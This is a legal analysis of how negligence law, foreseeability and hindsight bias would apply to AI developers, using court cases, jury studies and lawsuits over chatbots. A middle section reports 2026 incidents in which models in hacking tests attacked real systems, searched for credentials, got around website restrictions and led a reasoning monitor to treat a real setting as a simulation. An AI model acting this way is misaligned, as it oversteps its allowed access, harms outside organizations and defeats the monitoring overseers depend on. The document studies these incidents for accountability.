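A manufacturer must usually know more about its product's dangers than the people who use it. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court considered the case of Clarence Borel, who had developed two diseases from installing asbestos insulation for 33 years. The court held the manufacturers to the knowledge of experts. They had to keep up with scientific discoveries and test their own products as thoroughly as the danger warranted, rather than wait for others to discover the harm. The successful claim was for strict liability, but the court limited the duty to warn to dangers the manufacturers could reasonably have foreseen, so its reasoning also applies to negligence. The Restatement volume on products liability similarly treats sellers as knowing what reasonable testing would have revealed.

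The hospital can also use the $50,000 test that the developer could have run on the classifier to show what the developer should have known. If a careful developer would have run the test, a court can treat this developer as knowing the result. Otherwise, a company could skip testing and then plead ignorance. The rule covers only what reasonable testing would have found, not what a lucky test might have found.

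A professional can keep up with research without reading everything. In *Crawford v. Charing Cross Hospital*, an English case from 1953, a patient lost the use of an arm because of how an anesthetist had positioned it during an operation. *The Lancet* had published a warning about that position about six months earlier. The Court of Appeal held that missing one article was not negligent. An AI company could make the same argument about missing one of the thousands of papers published each year, but the argument would be less convincing from a frontier developer than from a small company that adapts someone else's model. The frontier developer employs people who write such papers, and it can run experiments on its model that outsiders cannot.

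English courts have expected companies that knew more about a risk to act on it sooner. *Baker v. Quantum Clothing* (2011) concerned knitting workers whose hearing had suffered at noise levels that official guidance then tolerated. The UK Supreme Court restored a trial judge's ruling that ordinary employers should have had protection in place by January 1990, and two large companies that understood the risk better by January 1985. The judge set each date about two years after the employer should have understood the danger, to allow time to introduce protection. On this approach, a developer with an expert safety team can be negligent at a time when a less informed rival is not.

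### How specific the foresight has to be

Whether the agent's unprompted break-in was foreseeable depends on how broadly a court describes the danger. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) examines how American courts describe it at each stage of a negligence case. When a jury considers breach, the exact injury does not have to be foreseeable. Abungu borrows an example from the law professor Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally negligent because they took the same risk.

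Abungu therefore sees no need to change the law on breach. The problem comes earlier, when the judge decides whether the developer owed a duty. Courts in some states consider at that stage whether the harm was foreseeable on the particular facts. Suppose a surgery-scheduling agent wrongly postpones an urgent heart operation and the patient dies. The developer could argue that nobody could have anticipated this error, and the judge might end the case before a jury heard about the developer's testing. Abungu would have judges treat any personal injury from an autonomous agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable for the purpose of duty. The developer could still argue to the jury that it had taken reasonable care.

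The proposal covers only personal injury, so it would help a patient hurt because the break-in shut down the hospital's equipment, but not the hospital suing over its own losses.

Abungu argues that developers choose unpredictability. They use large neural networks because those are more accurate than systems people can interpret, and they deliberately let agents act unsupervised. In Abungu's view, a company that made these "abstraction choices" should not escape liability because its system is unpredictable. But the more transparent alternatives Abungu lists, such as decision trees and rule-based systems, cannot do a coding agent's work, so for this product the choice is whether to build it. The argument is more persuasive as evidence that developers know their agents are unpredictable. A developer that knows this has a reason to take precautions that do not depend on predicting what the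 agent will do.

How much the developer must have foreseen therefore depends on the precaution. A limit on which outside systems the agent can reach protects against many kinds of failure, so the hospital need only show that agents were known to overstep their instructions. Training the agent against one particular kind of break-in would have required someone to think of it. However, knowing that agents misbehave gives a developer little idea of how often they do, so it cannot justify a very expensive precaution. It is enough to justify a $20,000 limit on network access, but perhaps not withholding the agent from everyone.

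Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, whom Abungu also discusses, object that liability for unforeseeable harm cannot make people more careful, because they cannot guard against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu answers that it could still encourage general caution and give injured people access to the courts. The point about caution holds for precautions like the network limit, which protect against harms the developer did not foresee. Access to the courts is a reason to compensate victims whether or not the developer did anything wrong.

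### Standards and repairs that come later

A document written after the accident can be good evidence on one of these questions and poor evidence on another. Hurwitz and Lu therefore distinguish between standards offered to show what could have been done and standards offered to show what people knew at the time. *Sappington v. Skyjack*, a 2008 federal appeals case about a scissor lift, supports using a later standard to show feasibility. If a 2027 standard calls for a device made entirely from parts on sale in 2025, someone could probably have built it in 2025.

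That would not prove that anyone in 2025 knew the device was necessary, just as the 1975 standard in *Fillingane v. Siemens* was not enough to prove common knowledge in 1974. Committees take time to write standards, so people may have known of the need earlier, and the plaintiff can prove that directly with the committee's drafts or the accident reports that prompted its work. For AI, even the inference about feasibility can be wrong when the gap is only a year, because a classifier that works well in 2027 may depend on a model that did not exist in 2026.

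If the defendant itself makes a change after an accident, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars the plaintiff from using that change to prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning. Many states have similar rules. The reasons are that companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs, and that even a careful company learns from accidents. The judge may admit the evidence for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or showing that the precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes its feasibility.

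*Tuer v. McDonald* (1997), decided under Maryland's version of the rule on later safety measures, shows how a defendant can avoid disputing feasibility. Eugene Tuer was waiting for heart surgery, and his doctors stopped his blood thinner beforehand to reduce the risk of bleeding. An emergency delayed the operation, and he had a cardiac arrest and died. The hospital then began keeping such patients on the drug until they reached the operating room. His widow wanted the jury to hear about this change because the surgeon had testified that restarting the drug would have been unsafe. Maryland's highest court kept the evidence out because the surgeon had said that restarting the drug was unwise, which did not amount to calling it infeasible.

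An AI developer could use the same approach. If it testifies that a classifier would have blocked too much legitimate work, the jury may never learn that it installed one a week after the break-in. But the hospital can probably introduce evidence of that installation if the developer testifies that no classifier could have been ready in time.

Rule 407 covers only measures taken after the plaintiff's own injury. If a model injures several people in succession, a later victim can offer as evidence a fix made after an earlier victim's injury but before their own. Courts generally do not apply the rule to changes made by companies that are not defendants. Many courts admit evidence of a company's investigation of an accident but exclude evidence of the repair that resulted from it.

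### After the release

A manufacturer's duties can continue after it has sold a product. General Motors learned soon after selling some 1953 Buicks that their power brakes could fail. It told dealers to fix the cars that came in for service but did not warn the owners. In *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959), the Michigan Supreme Court held that it should have warned them. But in *Gregory v. Cincinnati* (1995), the same court held that a manufacturer did not have to recall or upgrade an industrial press just because safer technology had appeared since the sale.

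The Restatement's rule on warnings after a sale is similarly limited. It applies only if the seller knows or has reason to know of a substantial risk, can identify users who are probably unaware of it, and can reach them with a warning they can act on. The risk must also be great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

These limits make sense when thousands of old machines are in other people's factories. A developer that hosts its model on its own servers can change it for every user at once, which makes it more like a railroad running its own trains than the seller of a press. Each day it keeps the model running is also new conduct, which a jury can judge by what the developer knew that day. Keeping the model running in June, after a series of break-ins, may be unreasonable even if releasing it in March was reasonable. A developer that instead published the model's weights cannot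 recall the copies, so its duty is closer to the one in *Comstock*.

A hosted model's developer still needs time to act, because a hurried fix can block legitimate work or weaken another safeguard. The two years in *Baker* would be far too long for software, but the reasonable time depends on what else the developer can do in the meantime. Switching off the agent's access to outside networks for a week may be much easier to justify than releasing an untested classifier that afternoon.

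### The 2026 testing incidents

Anthropic's 2026 disclosures provide a real sequence of dates, and we can work out what each date would prove without assuming that anyone was negligent. The incidents happened during hacking tests in which a model has to break into a fictional network and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the instructions told the models they had no internet access. But a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm involved in the tests, had left a connection open, and the models attacked real organizations.

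| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into a real system; Anthropic discovers this in August |
| April | The earliest of the incidents that Anthropic discloses in July takes place |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| July 23–24 | Anthropic begins searching its test records, stops all its hacking tests and finds three incidents |
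| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its findings and encourages other developers to run similar reviews |
| August 31 | Anthropic describes new safeguards for its tests |
| September 9 | Anthropic reports the January incident and a fuller analysis |
| October 9 | Anthropic reports less serious unintended actions by its models, some on real websites |

The danger was foreseeable in the incidents before July 21. Anthropic meant to keep the tests off the internet, and a model ordered to hack obviously might attack a real system if it can reach one. A developer could see the need to check the connection without predicting how a particular model would reason. Anthropic writes that neither it nor Irregular knew the connection was open, so a plaintiff would have to prove that a careful developer would have found it.

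The July report acknowledges that checking every route to the internet before the tests, and monitoring the logs in real time, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Anthropic's search of 141,006 test runs took only a day to find three incidents. But Anthropic began the search only after OpenAI's disclosure had shown what to look for, and it missed the January incident because it left out a set of records. A jury would need to know what checks careful developers were running that spring, and how far Anthropic could reasonably rely on its partner to isolate the test environment.

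A plaintiff who claims that Anthropic should have trained its models differently would have to show more specific foresight. In September, Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which models explained away evidence that their targets were real, and partly to recklessness in pursuing a task. It had described milder forms of both in earlier system cards. For example, Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials. A plaintiff would argue that these cards show Anthropic had notice, though only a card published before an incident could count. Anthropic could answer that its audits before release had given no sign of anything so severe. It had never run a hacking test that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real. That gap is easy to see in hindsight, and jurors would have to decide whether a careful tester would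 have noticed it earlier.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, but by September it had concluded that the models were misaligned. Like the 1975 standard in *Fillingane*, the September analysis does not prove what the company knew in July.

The August safeguards are strong evidence that such precautions were feasible. Within about a month, Anthropic had built a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test and alerts a human. It also required its partners to keep hacking tests offline by default and to verify this before each test. Under Rule 407, the organizations that the models had already attacked could not use these changes to prove negligence, but they could use them if Anthropic claimed that it could not have made them earlier. Rule 407 would not restrict anyone injured after August 31 from using them.

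Feasibility also depends on which monitor the plaintiff proposes. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior in the incidents. But another new monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious incident because Claude Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat the setting as a simulation.

### What the same dates prove about rivals

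The July disclosures also gave other frontier developers notice. OpenAI's showed that a model could escape a sealed environment, and Anthropic's showed that a model could do similar damage through an ordinary open connection. To prove what a rival knew in June, a plaintiff would need the rival's own records. But a company that still had not checked its test environments in October would find it hard to claim that nothing had alerted it. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, which shows how quickly one large company could act but does not set a deadline for companies with fewer staff or poorer records.

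By early September, systems at two companies provided evidence that automated monitoring was feasible. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had introduced tools meant to alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior, and to pause the model automatically if nobody resolved the alert in that time. Anthropic had built a similar system. A plaintiff suing a third developer could usually tell the jury about both systems, since Rule 407 generally does not cover changes made by companies outside the lawsuit.

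The rival could reply that its models are different, and there is some evidence for this. When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer Claude models did so roughly 30% of the time. If models from one company differ that much, another company's may differ more. But a developer that relies on this argument must have tested its own models.

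The October disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), concerned more ordinary work. It describes models submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the effects minimal, but it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

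The suspension shows that Anthropic could turn off live access, at least for a while, but not that a careful company would have done so in August, when the offline rule covered only hacking tests. Testing on the live web is more realistic, so turning off access could make some dangers harder to find before release.

Whether the summer's incidents gave notice of the October ones again depends on how the incidents are described. A model that is told to hack and attacks the wrong target has little in common with one that submits a form it should have left alone, except that both went too far to finish a task. That similarity might be enough to justify a precaution that imposes little burden, such as requiring a person to approve any form a model submits to a real website. It is a weaker reason to cut off web access altogether. After October 9, however, a rival developer whose model submitted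 a harmful form could no longer say that the problem was confined to hacking tests.

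## Hindsight in judging past precautions

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event as more foreseeable after learning that it happened. It is a particular problem in negligence cases because juries consider a missing precaution only after something has gone wrong. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision more harshly because it turned out badly. In the hospital's case, a juror with hindsight bias would think the developer should have seen the break-in coming. A juror with outcome bias might accept that the risk had looked small and still call the decision careless because patients suffered. A reliable figure for the risk would help correct hindsight bias but not outcome bias.

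### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff first described hindsight bias in a 1975 article. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of that article, reports three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, students read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some read only the account. The rest also read that one of four possible outcomes had occurred, which was false for most of them. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been. Students who read only the account of the war gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who also read that the British won gave it 57%.

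Knowing the outcome raised the average estimate in all 24 comparisons of this kind, by 10.8 percentage points on average, which roughly doubled the estimated odds. It also changed which facts seemed important. A remark that British officers learned caution after sharp reverses seemed much more important to students who thought the British had won than to those who thought the Gurkhas had.

The other two experiments are closer to what jurors do when they reconstruct what a careful developer would have thought before the break-in. When Fischhoff told students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. When he asked them to guess what students who didn't know the outcome had answered, the error was 8.7 points.

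Later researchers have found effects of very different sizes. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small overall correlation of 0.17, which means that knowing the outcome explained only about 3% of the variation in people's judgments. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found a larger effect, 0.6 of a standard deviation. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no difference in their main analysis and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons.

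FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one more failed replication, from 2024. The sentence it quotes from that study is almost identical to one in the Brazilian abstract, so the two failures may come from the same data. Hindsight bias is probably real, but the evidence does not support assuming that it strongly affects every juror.

### A drawbridge and a railroad

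Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested hindsight bias in a negligence case with 76 Stanford undergraduates. Each heard a half-hour recording with slides about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The city could spend $100,000 a year on a winter operator, who would raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. A flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth the money if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

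One group heard the evidence as a planning hearing and decided whether the city should hire the operator. The other group heard nearly the same evidence as a trial, after the city had gone without an operator and the river had flooded a bakery. Only 24% of the planning group would have hired the operator, so most would have made the same choice as the city, but 57% of the trial group held the city liable for that choice.

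The students decided alone, and nobody told those at the trial that the plaintiff has the burden of proof. Those who ruled against the city estimated the chance of a flood at about 18%, hardly more than the 16% given by the planners who wanted an operator, so some may have first decided that the city was to blame and then picked a number above 10% to match. That would be closer to outcome bias than to hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski think hindsight led to the verdicts, but acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether the students settled on the estimate or the verdict first.

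In *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases* (1999), Reid Hastie, David Schkade and John Payne showed adults eligible for jury service a video about a railroad that federal officials had ordered to stop running trains on a hazardous stretch of track. Some participants decided, before any accident, whether the railroad should have to obey the order. Others learned that the railroad had legally kept running trains and that an accident had then damaged a river and the property along it. This group decided whether the railroad should pay punitive damages.

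The figures appear in a companion article by Hastie and Viscusi, *What Juries Can't Do Well*, which also reports results from 95 state judges who were given the case. The table includes the drawbridge experiment for comparison.

| Participants | Against the defendant, before | Against the defendant, after | Average estimated risk, before | Average estimated risk, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, drawbridge | 24% | 57% | not reported | not reported |
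| Citizens, railroad | 33% | 67% | 34% | 59% |
| Judges, railroad | 15% | 25% | 20% | 36% |

Twice as many citizens called the railroad reckless as chose to keep it off the track. Without bias, one would expect fewer, because punitive damages require recklessness, which is much worse than negligence. The effect was slightly smaller among participants who played jurors than among those who gave a personal opinion.

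The size of the accident made no difference. When it caused $24 million of damage, 68% of citizens favored punitive damages, and when it caused $240,000, 66% did. Repairing the track would have cost $2.3 million, so an accident of the smaller size could not have justified the repair even if it had been certain to happen. (Some other experiments have found more hindsight bias after worse harm.)

The drawbridge experiment is better evidence than the railroad experiment that hindsight can make a prudent decision seem negligent. The railroad experiment does not show this, because with a $24 million loss, the repair was worth making if the chance of an accident was above 9.6%, and the average estimate was well above that even before the accident. Exxon helped fund Hastie and Viscusi's research while it was fighting a $5 billion punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill.

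### Whether judges do better

Hastie and Viscusi concluded that courts should rely more on judges. The increase in judges' rulings against the railroad, from 15% to 25%, could have been due to chance, although the researchers expected a larger sample would have confirmed it. But the judges' estimates of the risk rose by about the same proportion as the citizens'. Hastie and Viscusi suggest that judges differ from citizens mainly in how they apply the law after estimating the risk. The judges had signed up for a program in law and economics, so they may have been unusually comfortable with cost-benefit reasoning.

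Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, tested 167 federal magistrate judges for five common errors of judgment, including hindsight bias, and found that all five significantly affected their decisions. The judges seemed somewhat less prone than laypeople to two of the errors, but not to hindsight bias.

Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarizes a study in Germany in which Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan gave 84 judges a criminal negligence case, either with or without its outcome. Judges who knew the outcome considered the harm more foreseeable and were therefore more likely to find negligence. However, knowing the outcome had no significant effect when the researchers asked whether harm of some kind had been foreseeable.

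If that last result held up, hindsight in AI cases might greatly affect whether jurors think someone could have foreseen an agent breaking into a hospital for waiting-time data, but have less effect on whether they think someone could have foreseen agents overstepping their instructions. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suspect, though, that the result arose because the general question was vague and the two groups understood it differently.

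### How 5% becomes 10%

In the coding-agent example, the classifier cost $800,000. With a 5% yearly risk of a break-in, its expected saving was only $700,000, so leaving it out was reasonable. If the break-in leads jurors to estimate the yearly risk at 10%, the expected saving rises to $1.4 million and the same omission looks negligent.

An error of that size is plausible, because Fischhoff's students doubled the odds on average, which would turn 5% into about 9.5%. Even a much smaller error would make the classifier seem worth its cost, since the threshold is a risk of about 5.7%. Mistaking 5% for 10% matters less for some other precautions. The $20,000 limit on network access is worth having at either risk, and a $3 million safeguard that worked no better than the classifier would not be worth having at either. Hindsight bias is therefore most likely to change the conclusion when a precaution's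 costs and benefits are nearly equal, as they are for many disputed safeguards.

Jurors may also overestimate the classifier's effectiveness. Suppose the hospital's expert shows that the classifier would have flagged this attacker's requests. That is good evidence about this attack, but jurors may conclude that the developer should have expected the classifier to stop 60% of attacks, the better of its two possible results. Even with the risk at 5%, the expected saving would then be $1.2 million. If jurors make both mistakes, the expected saving rises to $2.4 million, three times the classifier's cost.

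Knowing the outcome also changes how people read old documents. Before release, the developer's engineers may have sent hundreds of messages about possible dangers, including fraud, harassment, stolen passwords and hospital break-ins. After the break-in, the message about hospitals looks like a warning that the company ignored. The jury needs to know how many other warnings the engineers sent and whether this one seemed more urgent than the others at the time.

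### When the outcome is evidence

A bad outcome can be good evidence of a bad decision, as Wittlin argues in *Hindsight Evidence*. Fischhoff and Beyth show how an outcome can properly change an estimate, using an urn that holds an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Someone draws four balls, returning each before drawing again, and gets two of each color, so the chance of blue seems to be 50%. If the fifth ball is blue, it makes sense to raise that estimate. But Fischhoff and Beyth believed that most such increases in real life come from people making events seem less surprising than they were.

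The same reasoning applies to the coding agent. Suppose its yearly risk of a break-in was equally likely to be 1% or 9%, an average of 5%. A break-in in the first year is nine times as likely at 9% as at 1%, so someone who learns of one should put a 90% chance on the higher figure. That raises the average risk to 8.2%, an unbiased estimate above the 5.7% at which the classifier is worth its cost.

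But 8.2% is an estimate for someone who knows about the break-in. A careful developer that could not have known whether 1% or 9% was correct would have used 5%, and the break-in is no reason to call its decision negligent. The break-in matters more if the hospital claims that a reasonable test would have revealed the 9% risk, because it makes it more likely that there was a high risk to find. The hospital still has to show that a careful developer would have run the test. The break-in could also be evidence that the developer was careless in a way its records don't show, if break-ins are much rarer among careful developers.

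Ideally, a judge would tell the jury which of these purposes the evidence serves. According to *Hindsight Evidence*, courts instead handle outcomes in a "scattershot fashion" and have not systematically considered whether an outcome is evidence of how probable it was beforehand.

People who estimate a risk beforehand can also be wrong. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that they may have a "foresight bias" and underestimate dangers that have not yet materialized. The drawbridge in their experiment was fictional, so there was no correct figure, and the jurors' estimates may have been no worse than the planners'. Kamin and Rachlinski answer that negligence law is supposed to hold defendants only to the precautions that seemed reasonable beforehand. This is convincing if the estimate was careful, but less so for a developer that wanted to release its agent before its rivals did and accepted a low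 estimate without checking it.

### Warnings, split trials and other remedies

The easiest remedy would be for the judge to warn the jury. Kamin and Rachlinski tried this with one of their trial groups, in which the judge said that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked jurors to think of all the ways events could have turned out differently. Of the jurors who were warned, 56% held the city liable, compared with 58% of those who weren't. With only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, but the result fits the wider research. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a review looking back on Fischhoff's article, concludes that warning people about the bias has "no discernible effect."

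People show less hindsight bias when they have to explain how the same facts could have led to a different result. Oeberst and Goeckenjan call this the only kind of deliberation that reliably helps, but note that nobody had tested it on judges deciding criminal negligence. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest a verdict form that requires jurors to write down other possible outcomes. In the hospital's case, jurors might have to list other harms the developer could have expected and how the classifier would have handled each. This would be a big change from California's yes-or-no question.

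The defense lawyer can try something similar in a closing argument. Merrie Jo Stallard and Debra Worthington reported in 1998 that such an argument could reduce the bias, but Hastie and Viscusi (2002), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards*, doubt that it would work for punitive damages. Their article replies to Richard Lempert, a law professor who had objected that participants in the railroad experiment never deliberated as a jury. Hastie and Viscusi agree that this is a reason for caution, but they cite research suggesting that discussion is unlikely to remove a strong bias that most members of a group share.

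Splitting the trial would not fully hide the outcome from the jury deciding whether the developer was careful, because jurors would guess from the lawsuit that something had gone wrong. Courts often try liability separately from damages, and some evidence suggests that this makes juries less likely to find liability. But jurors still learn that an accident occurred. The split hides only the amount of harm, which made no difference in the railroad experiment.

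It is easier to keep the outcome from an expert witness. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggest giving the expert in a medical case only what the doctor knew at the time. An AI expert could similarly receive the developer's pre-release test results, without learning about the break-in, and say which safeguards the agent needed. The file would be more convincing if it were mixed with files on several agents that had caused no trouble. This would not work for a widely reported incident, since any qualified expert would recognize it.

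Some law-and-economics scholars have proposed a higher burden of proof. In an ordinary civil case, a juror who is 60% sure that the developer was careless should find for the hospital, but not if the hospital needs clear and convincing evidence. The change would help in doubtful cases, but hindsight also makes jurors more certain. A juror who believes the risk was 10% may have no doubt that the developer should have used the classifier. Some hospitals with good claims would also lose under a higher burden because their records are incomplete. The drawbridge experiment gives no evidence on this remedy because the participants heard nothing about a burden of proof.

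Another proposal is to lower the standard of care. A court could, for example, find negligence only if the precaution's expected saving was at least twice its cost. The developer would then win even if jurors put the risk at 10%, since the expected saving of $1.4 million is less than twice $800,000. But jurors with no hindsight bias would excuse a developer that omitted an $800,000 precaution with a true expected saving of $1.5 million. No single correction can suit every jury, because the measured bias ranges from almost nothing to a doubling of verdicts against the defendant.

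Judges can also end weak cases before a jury hears them. This works best when a precaution would not have been worth its cost at any plausible level of risk. It is much less useful for the classifier, because if one qualified expert testifies to 5% and another to 10%, the judge would normally have to leave the choice to the jury. The judge also knows about the break-in, so early rulings reduce the problem only to the extent that judges resist hindsight better than jurors. *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017) reviews the wider research on judges and concludes that they are excellent decision makers who sometimes resist common errors but remain vulnerable to systematic ones.

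### Relying on what people did beforehand

In a 1998 article, Jeffrey Rachlinski argued that courts have already adapted to hindsight bias, even without the psychological research. Where they can, they rely on standards that existed before the accident, such as medical custom. In corporate law, the business judgment rule stops courts from second-guessing directors who made an informed decision in good faith. The rule against using later repairs to prove negligence keeps out some of the evidence most likely to make an accident look avoidable. Where no reliable earlier standard exists, negligence becomes more like strict liability, because defendants who took reasonable care may still be found liable.

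Rachlinski's account explains why custom can be valuable even when it is not an especially good guide to safety. Before the break-in, all five rivals had already chosen whether to use a classifier, so hindsight cannot have influenced their choices. But Hastie and Viscusi point out that nobody had tested whether asking jurors about custom reduces the bias, and that hindsight might distort jurors' judgments about custom too. For example, jurors who know about the break-in may find it harder to believe that going without a classifier was ever a respectable choice.

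Hindsight also distorts people's memory of their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. Up to six months after the trips, the researchers asked the same people to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. An engineer who testifies that the danger was obvious all along may be making the same mistake. A dated memo with a 5% risk estimate and the reasons for it is better evidence than that testimony of what the company believed.

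Such a memo can also hurt the developer, as Viscusi's experiments with the car company suggest. A company that expects lawsuits may write its records with a jury in mind. An outside tester's estimate, made before the release, would be more credible than one from the developer's lawyers.

### When there is little to check the jury's estimate against

With an older technology, a jury's estimate of the risk can usually be checked against other evidence. If a car company's crash statistics show that a part fails in five cars out of 100,000, a juror who thinks the figure is ten is plainly wrong, and the company's lawyer can show the jury the mistake.

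Qualified experts may put the yearly risk from the coding agent anywhere from 1% to 10%. A juror who settles on 10% because the break-in happened has chosen a number that one of the experts defended in court, so nobody can tell whether the juror found that expert more persuasive or couldn't imagine the break-in not happening. An appeal court would have no reason to overturn the verdict, because the evidence supports it.

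The other usual checks on hindsight bias are also weak. Evidence of custom can support either side, and the published standards do not specify an acceptable failure rate for coding agents. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that familiarity with a task can change the size of the bias, and few jurors have experience deciding which safeguards an AI agent needs.

Hastie and Viscusi expect jurors to be particularly harsh about new technologies and about risks that were hard to measure beforehand. They base this on general research about how people react to such risks, not on the railroad experiment. If they are right, jurors will judge a developer most harshly when it had the least information. The developer's best protection would be a risk estimate written down before the release, but jurors have good reason to distrust it, because a low estimate allowed the developer to release the agent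 without paying for the classifier.

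## What the first AI cases say about reasonable care

As far as public reports show, no jury had decided by early December 2026 whether a frontier developer was negligent. The nearest cases concern chatbots, a car's driver-assistance system and social media, and they have reached different stages. A complaint contains one side's allegations. A judge who refuses to dismiss it has only assumed those allegations are true, and a settlement normally leaves them undecided.

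| Case | Harm | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Suicide of a 14-year-old | Most claims survived a motion to dismiss in May 2025; settled in January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* and related suits | Suicides and other harm to users | Pending together in San Francisco |
| Florida State University suits | Campus shooting in April 2025 | Pending; OpenAI has asked for dismissal of at least one |
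| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Fatal crash in 2019 | $243 million verdict in August 2025; on appeal |
| Los Angeles social media trial | Harm to a young woman's health | $6 million verdict in March 2026; on appeal |

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a Florida teenager, died in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google that October. Two groups that represented her call her case the first wrongful death suit of its kind against an AI company, in a petition attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

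Garcia alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content and lacked proper means of reporting problems. Age checks, content filters and reporting tools are ordinary features of consumer software, so the company could hardly call them impossible. Around the time of the lawsuit, the company announced a pop-up message directing users to a suicide hotline, and in November 2025 it stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations. Both changes came after Sewell's death, so they would have been better evidence that such precautions were feasible than that the company had been negligent.

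Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing first that the First Amendment bars tort claims over allegedly harmful speech (reproduced in teaching slides from George Mason University, 2026). Judge Anne Conway rejected most of the motion. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a language model's output is speech. She also treated the app as a product, but only for Garcia's complaints about its design, not those about the ideas its characters expressed.

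That distinction could affect which precautions a plaintiff argues the defendant should have taken. An age check is clearly part of the design. Training a character to answer a suicidal teenager differently is harder to classify, because the complaint is partly about the words the model produced.

On negligence, Conway applied Florida's rule that someone who creates a foreseeable risk owes a duty to guard against it, and she found that Garcia had alleged enough to establish that duty. She did not have to decide which safeguards a careful company would have used, and the case settled before anyone did. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, counts the settlement among the signs that AI companies have fewer defenses than they think. The settlement is weak evidence of that, since a company that expects to win may still settle to avoid the publicity of a trial.

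### What the Raines say OpenAI left out

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in California on April 11, 2025. He had been talking to ChatGPT, then running on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, for up to four hours a day. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, they plead both negligence and strict products liability and describe the missing precautions in unusual detail.

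| Missing safeguard | Evidence that it was feasible | Difficulty for the Raines |
|---|---|---|
| Ending conversations about self-harm | ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text, and guidelines from 2022 called for refusing some self-harm content | Refusing to copy out a book is simpler than deciding when to stop talking to someone in distress |
| Acting on warning signs, for example by alerting parents | OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence | The same software gave his last photograph, which showed his preparations, a risk score of 0% |
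| Checking ages and requiring parents' consent | ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that he was 16 | OpenAI's parental controls came after his death, and a reporter got around them in minutes |
| Testing long conversations before release | OpenAI later tested GPT-4o this way, and its score on one self-harm measure fell from 100% to 73.5% | The parents must show that earlier tests would have led to a fix that worked |

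All of these figures come from the parents' lawyers. The fall to 73.5% is probably their best evidence on testing, because it suggests that an available method would have exposed a weakness the original tests missed. But OpenAI published that figure with GPT-5 in August 2025, so it does not prove what the company knew in April. In a blog post that August, OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The Raines will need internal records to find out when it learned this.

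They also allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google event in May 2024. If so, OpenAI had a commercial motive for shortening the tests, and a jury would have less reason to defer to its judgment. The allegation rests on press reports and former employees' remarks, which no court has examined yet.

### A safeguard that OpenAI removed

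The Raines rely most on a change in OpenAI's written instructions for the model. They allege that ChatGPT originally had to refuse any discussion of suicide. Five days before the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI instead instructed the model to give users in distress "space" to feel heard, point them to help, and not "change or quit the conversation." In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm out of its list of prohibited content and into a section calling for extra care.

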